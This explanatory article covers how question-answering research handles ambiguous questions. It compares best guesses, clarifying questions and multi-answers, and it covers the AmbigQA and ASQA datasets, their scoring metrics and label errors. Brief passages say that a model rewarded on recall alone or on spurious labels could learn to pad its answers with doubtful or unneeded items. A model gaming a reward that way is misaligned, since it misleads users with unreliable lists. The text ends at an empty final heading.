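# Answering every plausible reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking which one was meant

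## Questions with several readings and the ways to respond

An ambiguous question has at least two *readings*, or ways to understand it, each with a different answer. For example, "Who directed Scarface?" could refer to the gangster film Howard Hawks directed in 1932 or the remake Brian De Palma directed in 1983. A search engine or chat assistant can pick one film and name its director, ask the user which film they mean, or name both directors in one reply and say which film each made. The last response is a *multi-answer*. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built datasets and training methods around all three responses.

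*Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) includes the Scarface question and two rewrites of it, "Who directed the 1932 film Scarface?" and "Who directed the 1983 film Scarface?" A rewrite that leaves only one reading is called a *disambiguated question*. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) found that over half of the Google search questions they sampled were ambiguous.

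Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers. "Which novel does Scarface come from?" could refer to either film, but the answer is the same because both go back to the 1930 novel by Armitage Trail. Whether a question is ambiguous therefore depends on the facts as well as the wording, and the asker may not know the facts. Someone who asks "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" may not realize that there are two possible dates. Min and colleagues point out that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

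### Several correct answers, or too many to list

"Name a film by Hawks" has only one reading but many correct answers, since any of his 40 films will do. "The Big Sleep" is correct for everyone who makes the request, whereas "Brian De Palma" is a wrong answer to "Who directed Scarface?" for anyone asking about the 1932 film. "Which films did Hawks direct?" also has one reading, but its correct answer is a list. Amplayo and colleagues call such questions set-valued and give the example "What are the neighboring countries of South Korea?"

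The datasets do not separate ambiguous questions from questions with several correct answers very well. The South Korea question comes from a collection of supposedly ambiguous questions, which lists it as two questions, one about the country to the north and one about the country to the south. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, sorted a sample of ambiguous questions by hand and put 44% of them under "multiple valid outputs", with "When did west germany win the world cup?" as the example. Someone who asks that may have one tournament in mind or may want all the years. If they want all the years, a list is the complete answer, and a system that gives it has not resolved any ambiguity. Results on these datasets therefore probably make answering every reading look slightly better than it is.

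Other requests are too vague for anyone to list everything they might mean. A user who types only "Scarface" could want the plot, the cast, the novel or a place to watch the film. Min and colleagues contrast their own questions, in which the user clearly wants a particular fact, with the one-word search "dinosaur" from earlier research on clarifying questions. No sharp boundary separates requests with many readings from open-ended ones. Saparina and Lapata stop at five readings, which covers most cases in existing datasets, and suggest that questions with more may need a different approach, such as asking for clarification.

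### Where the readings come from

The survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025) sorts ambiguity into three broad types. Ambiguity is syntactic when a sentence has more than one grammatical structure, semantic when a word or phrase has more than one meaning, and contextual when the question leaves out something the answer depends on. For someone designing a reply, it is more useful to identify the specific details the question leaves open.

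Often it is unclear which person or thing the question refers to. Scarface is one example, and another is the survey's question about who played the "Weasley brother" in Harry Potter, since there are several brothers. Sometimes the time is unclear. The survey's example is a request to name the president of the United States, where the answer depends on the term of office. The event can also be unclear. "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" does not specify a tournament. In a subtler example from Min and colleagues, the question is in which season of the television series Grey's Anatomy two characters get married. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7.

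A sentence can also be ambiguous because the scope of a phrase is unclear, even when every word is clear. Tanjim and colleagues give the syntactic example "I saw the man with a telescope", in which the telescope may belong to the man or to the speaker. Saparina and Lapata give a more practical example, in which a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and the database returns a different list for each reading.

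How often each source of ambiguity appears depends on where the questions come from. In a random sample of 100 items from their data, Min and colleagues traced the ambiguity to events in 39% of items, the identity of a person or thing in 23%, and time in 13%. They traced it to a property the question left unspecified in 27%, such as whether a count of episodes includes a bonus episode, and to the type of answer wanted in 16%, as when "who sings" a song could mean the group or its lead singer. The figures total more than 100% because one question can belong to several categories. Scope is not among the categories, which is perhaps unsurprising for short factual searches.

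These labels are imprecise. Tanjim and colleagues mention a question about the "real name" of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film, which could mean the actress's name or the character's full name. One group of researchers classified it as missing information and another as a gap between literal and implied meaning. The survey also lists syntactic ambiguity as something neither clarifying questions nor long answers can handle. The film database example partly contradicts this. Saparina and Lapata write a good clarifying question for it ("Does the budget apply to both genres?") and a numbered list with one database query for each reading, but they could not write a single connected text that covers both.

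### Three replies to one question

The shortest reply is the *best-guess answer*, such as "Brian De Palma directed Scarface." It requires nothing more from the user, and it is correct if they meant the 1983 film. If they meant the 1932 film, it is wrong, and nothing in it reveals that there is another film. A user who knows both films will notice and ask again, but one who is checking a fact about 1930s cinema may copy down the wrong name. Saparina and Lapata consider silently committing to one reading frustrating for users and, in some settings, dangerous.

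Guessing is still often reasonable, because readings are seldom equally likely. Zhang and Choi observe that "She's from Boston" hardly ever refers to Boston, Georgia. Asking which Boston was meant would be tiresome.

A *clarifying question* postpones the answer. A system that asks "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 film?" names the director, Brian De Palma, only after the user replies "the 1983 one". Zhang and Choi divide the process into three steps, in which the system decides whether to ask, asks its question, and then answers using the user's reply. In their example, a user asks who won the US Open. Without asking, the system would answer "Novak Djokovic". If it asks which event and learns that the user means the women's singles, it answers "Coco Gauff".

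Asking for clarification can go wrong at each step. The system may ask when nearly everyone means the same thing, which wastes a turn. It may leave out the reading the user had in mind, so that the user has to correct the system before getting an answer. The user may also be unable to choose, since someone who has never heard of the 1932 film may not know which year to pick. Even when the user does choose, asking helps only if the system can then answer correctly. Zhang and Choi separate uncertainty about what the user means from ignorance of the fact. If a system can't identify the director of the 1932 film, learning that the user meant that film doesn't help.

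The multi-answer gives all the answers at once: "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake." The user reads a longer sentence, part of which they do not need, and picks out the part that fits without having to write anything. The years label each answer with the film it refers to. "Howard Hawks and Brian De Palma" contains both correct names, but most people would take it to mean that the two men directed one film together. Saparina and Lapata require labels by having the system write *interpretation-answer pairs*, each of which states one reading and then gives its answer. Other systems combine the readings in connected prose.

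If a system answers several readings of a question but misses the one the user meant, it fails that user much as a wrong guess would, and possibly worse, since a list tends to look complete. If it invents a reading, or includes one that nobody would intend, every user gets a longer answer and some may come away with a false belief. Longer answers are more of a burden in some settings. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, mention small screens and voice assistants, and a listener cannot skip ahead to the relevant half of a spoken sentence. Their system can also ask a clarifying question and then answer several of the remaining readings. Asked when the first Harry Potter came out, it can first find out whether the user means the book or the film and then, for the book, give both the British date (1997) and the American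 one (1998).

Tanjim and colleagues compare the options in similar terms. Their counterpart to the best guess is query rewriting, in which the system replaces the user's question with a clearer one before answering it. They rate this as high-risk because an incorrect assumption leads to a wrong answer, and the user usually doesn't see the rewritten question. They rate clarifying questions as low-risk but disruptive, and long answers that cover several readings as less disruptive than clarifying questions but more disruptive than rewriting. These ratings are the survey's own judgements and are not based on measurements of users. One of its diagrams labels clarifying questions "no risk if wrong", which seems to understate the risk, since a clarifying question can offer the user the wrong choices.

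### Scoring the replies

To compare systems, researchers collect the correct answers to each ambiguous question in advance and check replies against them. For the Scarface question, the annotated answers are Hawks and De Palma. *Recall* is the share of the annotated answers that the reply contains. *Precision* is the share of the reply's answers that match an annotated one. If a system names Hawks, De Palma and Oliver Stone, who wrote the 1983 film but did not direct it, its recall is 2/2 because it found both directors. Its precision is 2/3 because one of its three names is wrong.

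Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. A system could reach perfect recall by naming every director it has ever come across, and it could usually protect its precision by giving only the one answer it is surest of. Researchers therefore often combine the two in the *F1 score*, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reply with Oliver Stone has an F1 of 0.8. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot make up for very poor precision with excellent recall. *Full coverage* is the share of questions for which the reply contains every annotated answer. It is stricter about omissions, since a reply that finds three answers out of four has a recall of 3/4 but counts as a failure. Wrong extra answers do not affect it.

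| Directors named in the reply | Recall | Precision | F1 | Every answer covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 | No |
| Hawks, De Palma | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Hawks, De Palma, Stone | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 | Yes |
| De Palma, Stone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | No |

Some studies apply the same formula to words instead of whole answers. If the correct answer is "Brian De Palma" and the system writes "De Palma", both of its words are right and it has two of the three it needed, which again gives 0.8. This F1 score measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, so it is not comparable with one that counts readings.

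All of these numbers depend on the annotated list. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) cautions that the annotated readings of questions people asked Google Search reflect what annotators could find on Wikipedia, which need not be what the users meant. Berant and colleagues looked through the AmbigQA data by hand and found some wholly implausible readings. A system that sensibly leaves out such a reading gets a lower recall score.

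The table has no row for the clarifying question because it names no director and can't earn a score until somebody replies. Real people are slow and expensive to recruit for thousands of conversations, so researchers often use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. In Berant and colleagues' version, the simulator receives the ambiguous question and one hidden reading, say the 1932 film, while the assistant sees only "Who directed Scarface?" If the assistant asks which film, the simulator answers according to its hidden reading, but is instructed not to reveal the disambiguated question. If the assistant sends a multi-answer, the simulator picks out the part that fits its reading. It then reports a final answer, which the program compares with the correct answer for the hidden reading.

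The result depends on how the hidden readings are chosen. Berant and colleagues draw them with equal probability, so an assistant that always replies "Brian De Palma" would be right in about half of its Scarface conversations. If nine out of ten real users meant the 1983 film, the same reply would be right 90% of the time.

The same setup can also be used to train a model. A *reward* is a number that a program computes for a reply or a whole conversation, and training adjusts the model to produce high-reward behaviour more often. The reward might be recall, precision or, as in the work of Berant and colleagues, accuracy minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the final answer. Recall doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model trained on recall alone could learn to add doubtful ones, such as Oliver Stone, to its list.

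## AmbigQA: a separate answer for each reading

Min and colleagues built the first large dataset in which the correct reply to an ambiguous question contains several answers. In their task, AmbigQA, a system receives one question and returns a list of pairs, each with a disambiguated question and its answer. For a question about the Harry Potter release date, the list has one pair for the London premiere and one for the general release. The disambiguated questions must keep as much of the user's wording as possible, and the answers must be equally plausible. If the original question has only one answer, the system returns the question unchanged with that answer.

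The AmbigQA dataset is called AmbigNQ because its 14,042 prompt questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had assumed that each of these questions had a single answer, but five people had annotated each test question, and on average two of them gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time. Some of the disagreement is in wording, because Min and colleagues compared the answers as strings of text, but they attribute much of it to ambiguity.

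### Finding the readings on Wikipedia

Min and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker received a prompt question and searched only English Wikipedia for every plausible answer, which usually took several searches and several pages. Workers who found more than one answer wrote a disambiguated question for each. Workers earned 75 cents per question and could skip any that seemed too subjective or too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?"

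For each development question (used to tune systems) and each test question (used for final scores), two workers independently searched for answers and listed question-answer pairs. For 37% of these questions, the two lists matched exactly and nobody checked them further. For the rest, a third worker read both lists and approved them, rejected them or combined their valid pairs. Each training question had only one worker and no check.

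Workers often produced different lists. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the other's, the F1 was 60.8 out of 100. For 24% of questions, one worker missed a pair that the other found or included an invalid one. The third worker's check seems to have fixed many of these problems. When two of the authors went over 50 of the checked questions, their answers matched the workers' with an F1 of 89.0.

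### How many readings each question has

| Answers found | Training (10,036 questions) | Development (2,002) | Test (2,004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 49% | 44% |
| 2 | 24% | 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| 4 or more | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Over half of the development and test questions are ambiguous, but workers found several answers for only 47% of the training questions, which brings the share for the whole dataset to just under half. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because a single worker misses more answers.

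The test figure is probably too high for a different reason. A question entered the collection if at least one annotator had found a short answer to it. Test questions had five annotators and the others had one. If half of all annotators would find no short answer to a question, it had a 50% chance of entering the development set but a 97% chance of entering the test set. The test set therefore has a larger share of difficult questions.

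### Scoring the answers and the rewrites

An answer counts as correct if it matches one of the forms that the annotators accepted, such as "Michael Jordan" or "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". The score for answers alone is then the ordinary F1. To score the rewrites as well, Min and colleagues give each of the system's pairs a value *c* between 0 and 1. If the answer is wrong, *c* is 0. If it is right, *c* is the similarity between the system's rewrite and the annotators' rewrite for that answer. With *m* pairs from the system and *n* from the annotators:

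precision = (sum of *c*) / *m*

recall = (sum of *c*) / *n*

A rewrite shares most of its words with the prompt question, so an unchanged copy of the question can score well on a similarity measure. When Min and colleagues tried BLEU, a standard measure of overlapping words and phrases, a program that copied the question scored 47.4, while their trained rewriting model scored 40.1. They therefore introduced EDIT-F1, which gives a copy a score of zero because it compares only the words that each rewrite adds to or removes from the prompt question.

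One example in AmbigQA is the prompt question "Where was snow white and the huntsman filmed?", for which the annotators found three answers. The beach scenes were filmed at Marloes Sands Beach, the castle scenes on Gateholm island, and the principal photography took place in the United Kingdom. The system found Marloes Sands Beach and the United Kingdom but missed Gateholm island.

| Answer | Annotators' edits | System's edits | Edits in common | EDIT-F1 |
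|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marloes Sands Beach | Remove "was", "the"; add "were", "beach", "scenes", "for", "predominantly" | The same, with "mostly" for "predominantly" | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| United Kingdom | Remove "the"; add "principal", "photography", "for" | Remove "the"; add "principal", "photography" | 3 of the annotators' 4 | 0.86 |

The two values add up to 1.71, so precision is 1.71/2, or 0.86, recall is 1.71/3, or 0.57, and the F1 is 0.69. For the answers alone, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and the F1 is 0.80. The example also shows that EDIT-F1 is rough, since the system loses credit for writing "mostly" where the annotators wrote "predominantly" and gains credit for dropping "the" from the film's title.

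### The first systems

Min and colleagues first tried to disambiguate a question before looking anything up. One model predicted whether the question was ambiguous, another wrote the disambiguated questions, and an existing question-answering system answered them. This approach had an F1 of only 24.8 for answers on the test set. The first model was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always giving the more common label. The rewritten questions sounded sensible but often did not fit the facts. One was about where Snow White and the Huntsman was filmed in 2017, although the film came out in 2012.

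Systems that read Wikipedia first did better. The simplest scored every candidate answer and kept those above a threshold, for an F1 of 32.3. SpanSeqGen, the main system, retrieved 100 passages, put the most relevant first and generated its answers one after another, for an F1 of 33.5. The best version combined several copies of SpanSeqGen and used co-training to add training data. The copies received a question from the original collection with its one known answer, and if most of them produced the same additional answer, Min and colleagues added it to the training data. This version reached an F1 of 35.9 overall and 26.0 on questions with several answers. On those questions, its score for answers and rewrites together was 6.3.

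Most of the errors were omissions. On development questions with several answers, the best version had a precision of 49.6 and a recall of 25.3. Min and colleagues also checked 50 of its replies by hand. Of the 28 questions with several annotated answers, it answered one completely and 20 partly, and for 15 of those 20 it gave only one answer. It had learned to give best-guess answers most of the time, but its answer was arguably the likeliest one in only 4 of those 15 cases.

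Shao and Huang (2021), in *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework*, found that missing evidence was only part of the problem. They built a similar system and gave it passages containing correct answers whenever the search had found any. The passages for the development questions contained 3,670 correct answers, and the system gave 1,554 of them. They then took 179 questions on which it had missed an answer and removed passages that supported an answer it had given. For 43.6% of these questions, a missing answer now appeared. Whether the system gave one valid answer therefore depended partly on how much evidence it received for another. Their own system avoids this by collecting candidate answers from each passage separately, then checking each candidate against its own evidence.

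These scores are now of historical interest because current models are far stronger, but leaving out valid answers is still a problem.

### The case for an immediate and complete answer

Min and colleagues prefer a multi-answer to a clarifying question because a clarifying question prolongs the user's search, whereas a list of answers with disambiguated questions is "a complete and immediate solution". Someone who asks where Snow White was filmed gets the beach, the castle and the country in one turn. The paper does not test this on users, and its conclusion names usefulness to end users as a matter for future work. (The preference test on these questions came later, with a dataset called CAmbigNQ.)

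The reply is immediate by definition. It is complete and still convenient only if the list is short, contains every reading and gives the right answer to each.

Nearly three quarters of the ambiguous development questions in AmbigNQ have only two or three answers, partly because the instructions to workers kept the lists short. For a question such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", workers covered at most the three most recent seasons before 2018, and they could skip the most ambiguous questions. A deployed system has to respond to those questions too, although it doesn't have to list every reading.

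Completeness is the weaker part of the argument, even with recent models. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer to 100 ambiguous questions whose labels they had corrected by hand. They counted an answer as missing only if GPT-5.5 could reliably give it when asked the disambiguated question. Even so, its list matched the reference exactly for only 35% of the questions. Precision averaged 79% and recall 69%, so the model left out nearly a third of the answers it could have given.

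Tang and colleagues tried to improve the lists by having the model check itself. It lists candidate answers six times, writes a disambiguated question for each candidate and answers that question ten times. A candidate stays on the list if it comes back in at least six of the ten attempts. This raised the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's share of exact matches from 28% to 54%, but GPT-5.5 stayed at 35%. The check can remove wrong candidates, but it can't add a reading that the model never proposed, and GPT-5.5 proposes few wrong candidates.

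The task gets harder when each reading requires its own research. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEEPAMBIGQA*, generated 3,600 questions from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, half of them with an ambiguous name. One asks which films the cast members of City of God have directed, and two films have that title. The ambiguous questions have 3.3 readings and 10.3 answers on average. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a tool for searching Wikipedia, gave the exact set of answers to 13% of them. It did so for only 21% of the unambiguous questions, so much of the difficulty is in collecting long lists rather than noticing the readings. A program composed these questions, and ordinary searches are usually simpler. But precision was typically above 70% while recall was much lower, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a multi-answer. A user who checks a few of the items will mostly find them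 correct and has no way to tell that others are missing.

The results undermine the claim that a multi-answer is complete, but they don't show that a clarifying question would be better. A system that misses the 1932 Scarface can't offer it as an option either. An open question such as "Which film do you mean?" could bring out the missing reading, but the user can also supply it after a multi-answer.

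### Errors in the labels

The third condition, that the answers are right, is hard to test with AmbigNQ because some of its own answers are wrong. For 29.4% of the development questions, AmbigNQ's answers do not include the one from Natural Questions. Min and colleagues examined 50 of these cases and judged their own answers correct in 92% and wrong or incomplete in the other 8%. Most of the mismatches came from differences in wording, errors in Natural Questions or changes over time.

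People often disagree about which questions are ambiguous. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), an analysis of a contest between question-answering systems, raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 22.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

Tang and colleagues found the original labels too unreliable to score against, so they corrected their 100 questions and called the result AmbigQA-HQ. They selected 96 from AmbigQA and wrote 4 new ones to cover further kinds of ambiguity. They discarded questions that AmbigQA treats as ambiguous but that support only one answer as worded. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" is one question in two parts, and AmbigQA lists the parts as two readings. For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", AmbigQA lists versions from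 2017, 2016 and June 2014, although only one version can be the latest. The instruction to cover up to three recent events probably explains that list.

Even the questions they kept needed repairs. Some lacked plausible readings, which Tang and colleagues added. Others had the faults below.

| Fault | Question | AmbigQA | AmbigQA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite still has several answers | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | "Eliminator girls", with three names | A separate rewrite for each woman |
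| The question does not support a reading | When did "The Haves and the Have Nots" start? | The series, the stage play and three single episodes | The series and the stage play |
| Several rewrites have the same answer | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six rewrites for two people | Two rewrites for two people |
| The answer is wrong | When was the first "Texas Chainsaw Massacre" movie made? | July 1974 | July–August 1973 |

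Tang and colleagues do not report how often each fault occurs. They also hand-picked the questions in AmbigQA-HQ, so it can't show how common the faults are in AmbigQA as a whole.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) do give counts in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because no one place called Georgia has both Tbilisi and Atlanta as its capital. "Where is the Colosseum?" also has several valid answers (Rome, Italy, Europe), but they are all true of the same building, so the question isn't ambiguous.

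To apply this test, AmbigQA treats two answers as one reading if a single response could include both without making either one wrong, irrelevant or misleading. This merges answers that belong on one list, such as the filming locations of a Pirates of the Caribbean film, and answers that are more or less specific, such as the mountain, state and country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows. It also merges different aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist behind "Crazy Little Thing Called Love". By these rules, the Snow White question has only one reading, because the film's makers used both the beach and the island, and both are in the United Kingdom.

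Lee and colleagues reviewed 2,000 AmbigNQ questions by hand and set aside 321 whose answers change over time. Among the remaining 1,679, they changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. They also corrected wrong or outdated answers to 73 questions and added missing answers to 56. Judging by their totals, 605 of the 1,679 questions were originally labelled ambiguous, so about a third of those lost the label. At least in this sample, annotators mistook several valid answers for several readings much more often than they got an answer wrong.

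Some of those 206 changes are debatable, and even people who set out to clean the same data disagree on what counts as a reading. Min and colleagues treat the group and its lead singer as separate readings of "who sings", and someone who wants the singer's name learns little from the band's name. Tang and colleagues keep the writer and the singer of "Total Eclipse of the Heart" as separate readings, though the rule about aspects of one thing would arguably merge them.

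The disagreement matters less when a system answers every reading than when it asks a clarifying question. "Hillsong Live, with Brooke Ligertwood as lead singer" is a good reply whether the question has one reading or two. Asking "Do you mean the group or the singer?" wastes a turn if the user would have accepted either answer.

### What faulty labels do to systems that list everything

When the labels include spurious readings, a system can score higher by giving unneeded answers. Suppose a system answers the question about iPhone software with only the latest version. AmbigQA lists three versions, so the system's precision is 1/1 and its recall is 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. A system that adds the two older versions scores 1.0, even though the user did not ask for them. A model trained on many such labels would learn to add unneeded answers too.

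Missing readings have the opposite effect. If a question has three valid readings and the annotators found two, a system that answers all three has a precision of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. It would score 1.0 if it left out the reading the annotators missed. This error is probably more common in the training questions, which only one worker annotated, so a model may learn to give too few answers even if the test labels are better. Under full coverage, one spurious reading is enough to make a sensible reply count as a failure.

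The results from Tang and colleagues suggest that label errors have a large effect on scores. GPT-5.5's lists had an average F1 of 68 on AmbigQA-HQ and 47 on 1,000 questions with the original AmbigQA labels. Precision fell from 79% to 55%, a larger drop than in recall, as one would expect if many of the "wrong" answers fit valid readings that the annotators had missed. But the two sets contain different questions, and the hand-picked ones in AmbigQA-HQ may be easier, so label errors may not account for the whole gap.

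The labels also affect comparisons between ways of replying. If a user simulator draws its hidden reading from the iPhone list, it will sometimes play a user who asks for the latest version but wants the one from 2014. A reasonable best guess is then marked wrong, which makes giving multiple answers and asking a clarifying question look more useful than they are. Berant and colleagues filter the AmbigQA questions before training on them, which should remove some of these cases. Other researchers have built datasets on the same labels, including ASQA, where the correct reply is a paragraph that covers every reading.

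## ASQA: one paragraph that covers every reading

"Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers, Charles X and Louis-Philippe. In AmbigQA, a perfect reply lists both kings, each with a question that fits only him. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) argue that such a list can leave the user puzzled, because it omits the revolution that replaced one king with the other that summer. People often ask an ambiguous question because they don't know why it has several answers. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore wanted a paragraph that gives every answer and explains how the answers relate. Their dataset, whose name stands for Answer Summaries for Questions which are Ambiguous, pairs 6,316 questions with paragraphs that people wrote.

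### How people wrote the paragraphs

Stelmakh and colleagues started with the 7,207 AmbigQA questions that at least one annotator had found ambiguous, each with between 2 and 46 readings. They removed 417 questions with more than six readings, so that the answers would fit into a coherent text, and another 474 because the writers had doubts about AmbigQA's readings. The rest make up a training set of 4,353 questions, a development set of 948 and a test set of 1,015.

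Removing the 417 questions with more than six answers, about 6% of the total, is an admission that a paragraph has room for only so many readings. The writers' paragraphs average 64.8 words, and *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (Sun, Cohen and Salakutinov, 2023) counts 3.4 short answers per question, which works out to about 19 words per answer. At that rate, six answers would take about 115 words and 46 would take almost 900. The limit of six is a practical choice and isn't based on a test of how much people are willing to read. It also means that nobody can use ASQA to study the questions that would need the longest multi-answers.

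The 27 writers were native English speakers who worked on the task full time. For each question, they received AmbigQA's list of disambiguated questions and answers, along with the Wikipedia pages its annotators had visited. Their paragraph had to read fluently, stay within what Wikipedia supports, contain every short answer, and explain where the ambiguity came from and how the answers were related. In a first practice round, some writers left out readings, so Stelmakh and colleagues trained them by video and set an exam. The writing software also displayed a warning when a short answer was missing.

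Writing a paragraph took 15 minutes on average. At $17.80 an hour, each paragraph cost about $4.45, compared with 75 cents for a question in AmbigQA, whose workers also had to find the readings. Explaining how several answers fit together is evidently slow even for someone who already has the answers.

Amplayo and colleagues reprint the human-written answer to "Who landed the first 900 on a skateboard?" It first defines a 900 as an aerial spin of two and a half turns on a ramp, then covers disputed claims to 900s before 1999, the most prominent being for Danny Way in an early Santa Cruz film in 1989. It gets to Tony Hawk only after that, though he generally gets the credit for landing the first 900, at the 1999 X Games after ten failed attempts.

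The paragraph tells the user that the two claims conflict and that one is more widely accepted, which a list of names would not. But it is 87 words long, and Hawk's name appears only after almost 50. The first sentence defines a trick that anyone asking the question probably knows. "Tony Hawk, at the 1999 X Games, though some credit Danny Way with an earlier one in 1989" would convey the same dispute in 18 words.

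### Scoring a paragraph

A program can check a list of answers more easily than a paragraph, where the answers are mixed in with other text. Saparina and Lapata criticize the paragraph format because its lack of explicit structure complicates both scoring and later use. Stelmakh and colleagues use several scores to deal with the scoring problem.

The simplest measure is *exact match*, the share of the annotated short answers whose wording appears in the paragraph. A paragraph can score well even if it uses those words in false statements. One ASQA question is about who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, and the annotated answers are Rick Kriseman for 2017, Kriseman again for 2013 and Bill Foster for 2009. In a paragraph by T5, a Google language model, Kriseman wins a 2016 election that never took place, and his opponent Rick Baker wins in 2017. Under exact match, this paragraph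 gets 2/3, because Kriseman's name is the right answer to two of the three readings.

The second score, *Disambig-F1*, is a better test of whether a user could find the right answer. A separate model, RoBERTa, which its developers trained to find answers in a text, receives the paragraph and one disambiguated question, such as "Who directed the 1932 film Scarface?" It picks out the words that seem to answer the question, and a program computes their word-level F1 against the correct answer. This happens for every reading. The program averages the results for each question and then averages across all questions:

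Disambig-F1 = average over questions of (sum of the word-level F1 scores / number of readings)

Stelmakh and colleagues use *ROUGE-L* to compare the system's paragraph with one written by a human. The metric is based on the longest series of words that appear in both paragraphs in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the system's paragraph, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the human paragraph, and ROUGE-L is their F1. Each development and test question has two human paragraphs, and the better match counts.

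The overall score, DR, is the geometric mean of the last two:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Like F1, a geometric mean drops quickly when either number is low.

Suppose the human paragraph for the Scarface question is the 14-word sentence "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film, and Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake". The table shows the scores for four possible replies. These scores assume that the reading model answers correctly when the reply contains enough information, and that it chooses the same name for both questions when the reply gives only the two names.

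| Reply | Exact match | Disambig-F1 | ROUGE-L | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Hawks and Brian De Palma. | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake. | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Brian De Palma directed the 1983 remake, and Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The human paragraph plus 14 words about the cast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

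Disambig-F1 penalizes the missing labels in the first reply, but exact match does not. ROUGE-L gives much less sensible scores here. The third reply only swaps the two halves of the human paragraph, yet it scores lower than the best guess, which leaves out Hawks.

Paragraphs written by people also score well below the maximum. When Stelmakh and colleagues scored one writer's paragraph against the other's, ROUGE-L was 49.4 out of 100. The paragraphs contained 98.4% of the short answers, but Disambig-F1 was only 77.4, partly because the other answers in a paragraph make it harder for the reading model to find the right one. Human judges could answer 94.3% of the disambiguated questions using a sample of the same paragraphs. A system's Disambig-F1 therefore understates how much a person could learn from its reply.

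### What the judges preferred

Stelmakh and colleagues also judged answers to 45 development questions themselves, without knowing who or what had written each answer. They split the six answers to each question into three pairs and compared each pair on comprehensiveness, fluency and overall impression, giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie. They also checked how many of AmbigQA's disambiguated questions each answer resolved.

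One of the six answers was the Wikipedia passage that a search system ranked first. Three came from T5, given zero, one or five retrieved passages. People wrote the other two. One group had AmbigQA's list of readings, as in the dataset itself, and the other had to find the readings from the ambiguous question alone.

| Answer | Average words | Disambig-F1 | DR | Readings answered, according to judges (%) | Overall preference (%) |
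|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Wikipedia passage | 196.8 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| T5, no passages | 62.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 21.1 |
| T5, one passage | 63.0 | 21.2 | 29.2 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| T5, five passages | 71.6 | 26.4 | 33.7 | 28.0 | 36.7 |
| People without the list | 73.5 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 52.7 | 74.4 |
| People with the list | 64.8 | 77.4 | 61.8 | 94.3 | 88.9 |

The judges clearly preferred the human answers. People without the list answered only about half of the annotated readings but earned 74.4% of the available points for overall impression. They scored 66.7% for fluency, while no system scored above 42.2%. The judges evidently valued good writing and could like an answer that left out some of the annotated readings.

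The Wikipedia passage is the most useful case for judging length. It answered more readings than any of the T5 paragraphs and beat them on comprehensiveness and fluency, but its overall score was slightly lower than T5 with one passage, which used a third as many words. Stelmakh and colleagues conclude that answers must be concise as well as correct. The evidence for this is weak, because each kind of answer took part in only 45 comparisons and the difference of 3.3 percentage points amounts to one win and one tie. Still, the longer text's extra coverage gave it no visible advantage in overall score.

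Of the automatic scores, DR had the highest correlation with the judges' overall preferences, at 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Disambig-F1 and 0.82 for ROUGE-L. But these correlations rest on just six points, and the two human groups are far ahead of the rest. Among the three answers that used retrieved text, T5 with five passages scored highest on DR, but the judges ranked it last. The study supports using DR to tell good human writing from the output of 2022 models, but it gives little reason to think that readers would notice a gain of one or two points.

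The judges compared paragraphs only with other long answers, never with a short list, a best guess or a clarifying question, so the results don't show whether someone who asks an ambiguous question would want a paragraph at all.

### Do longer answers score higher?

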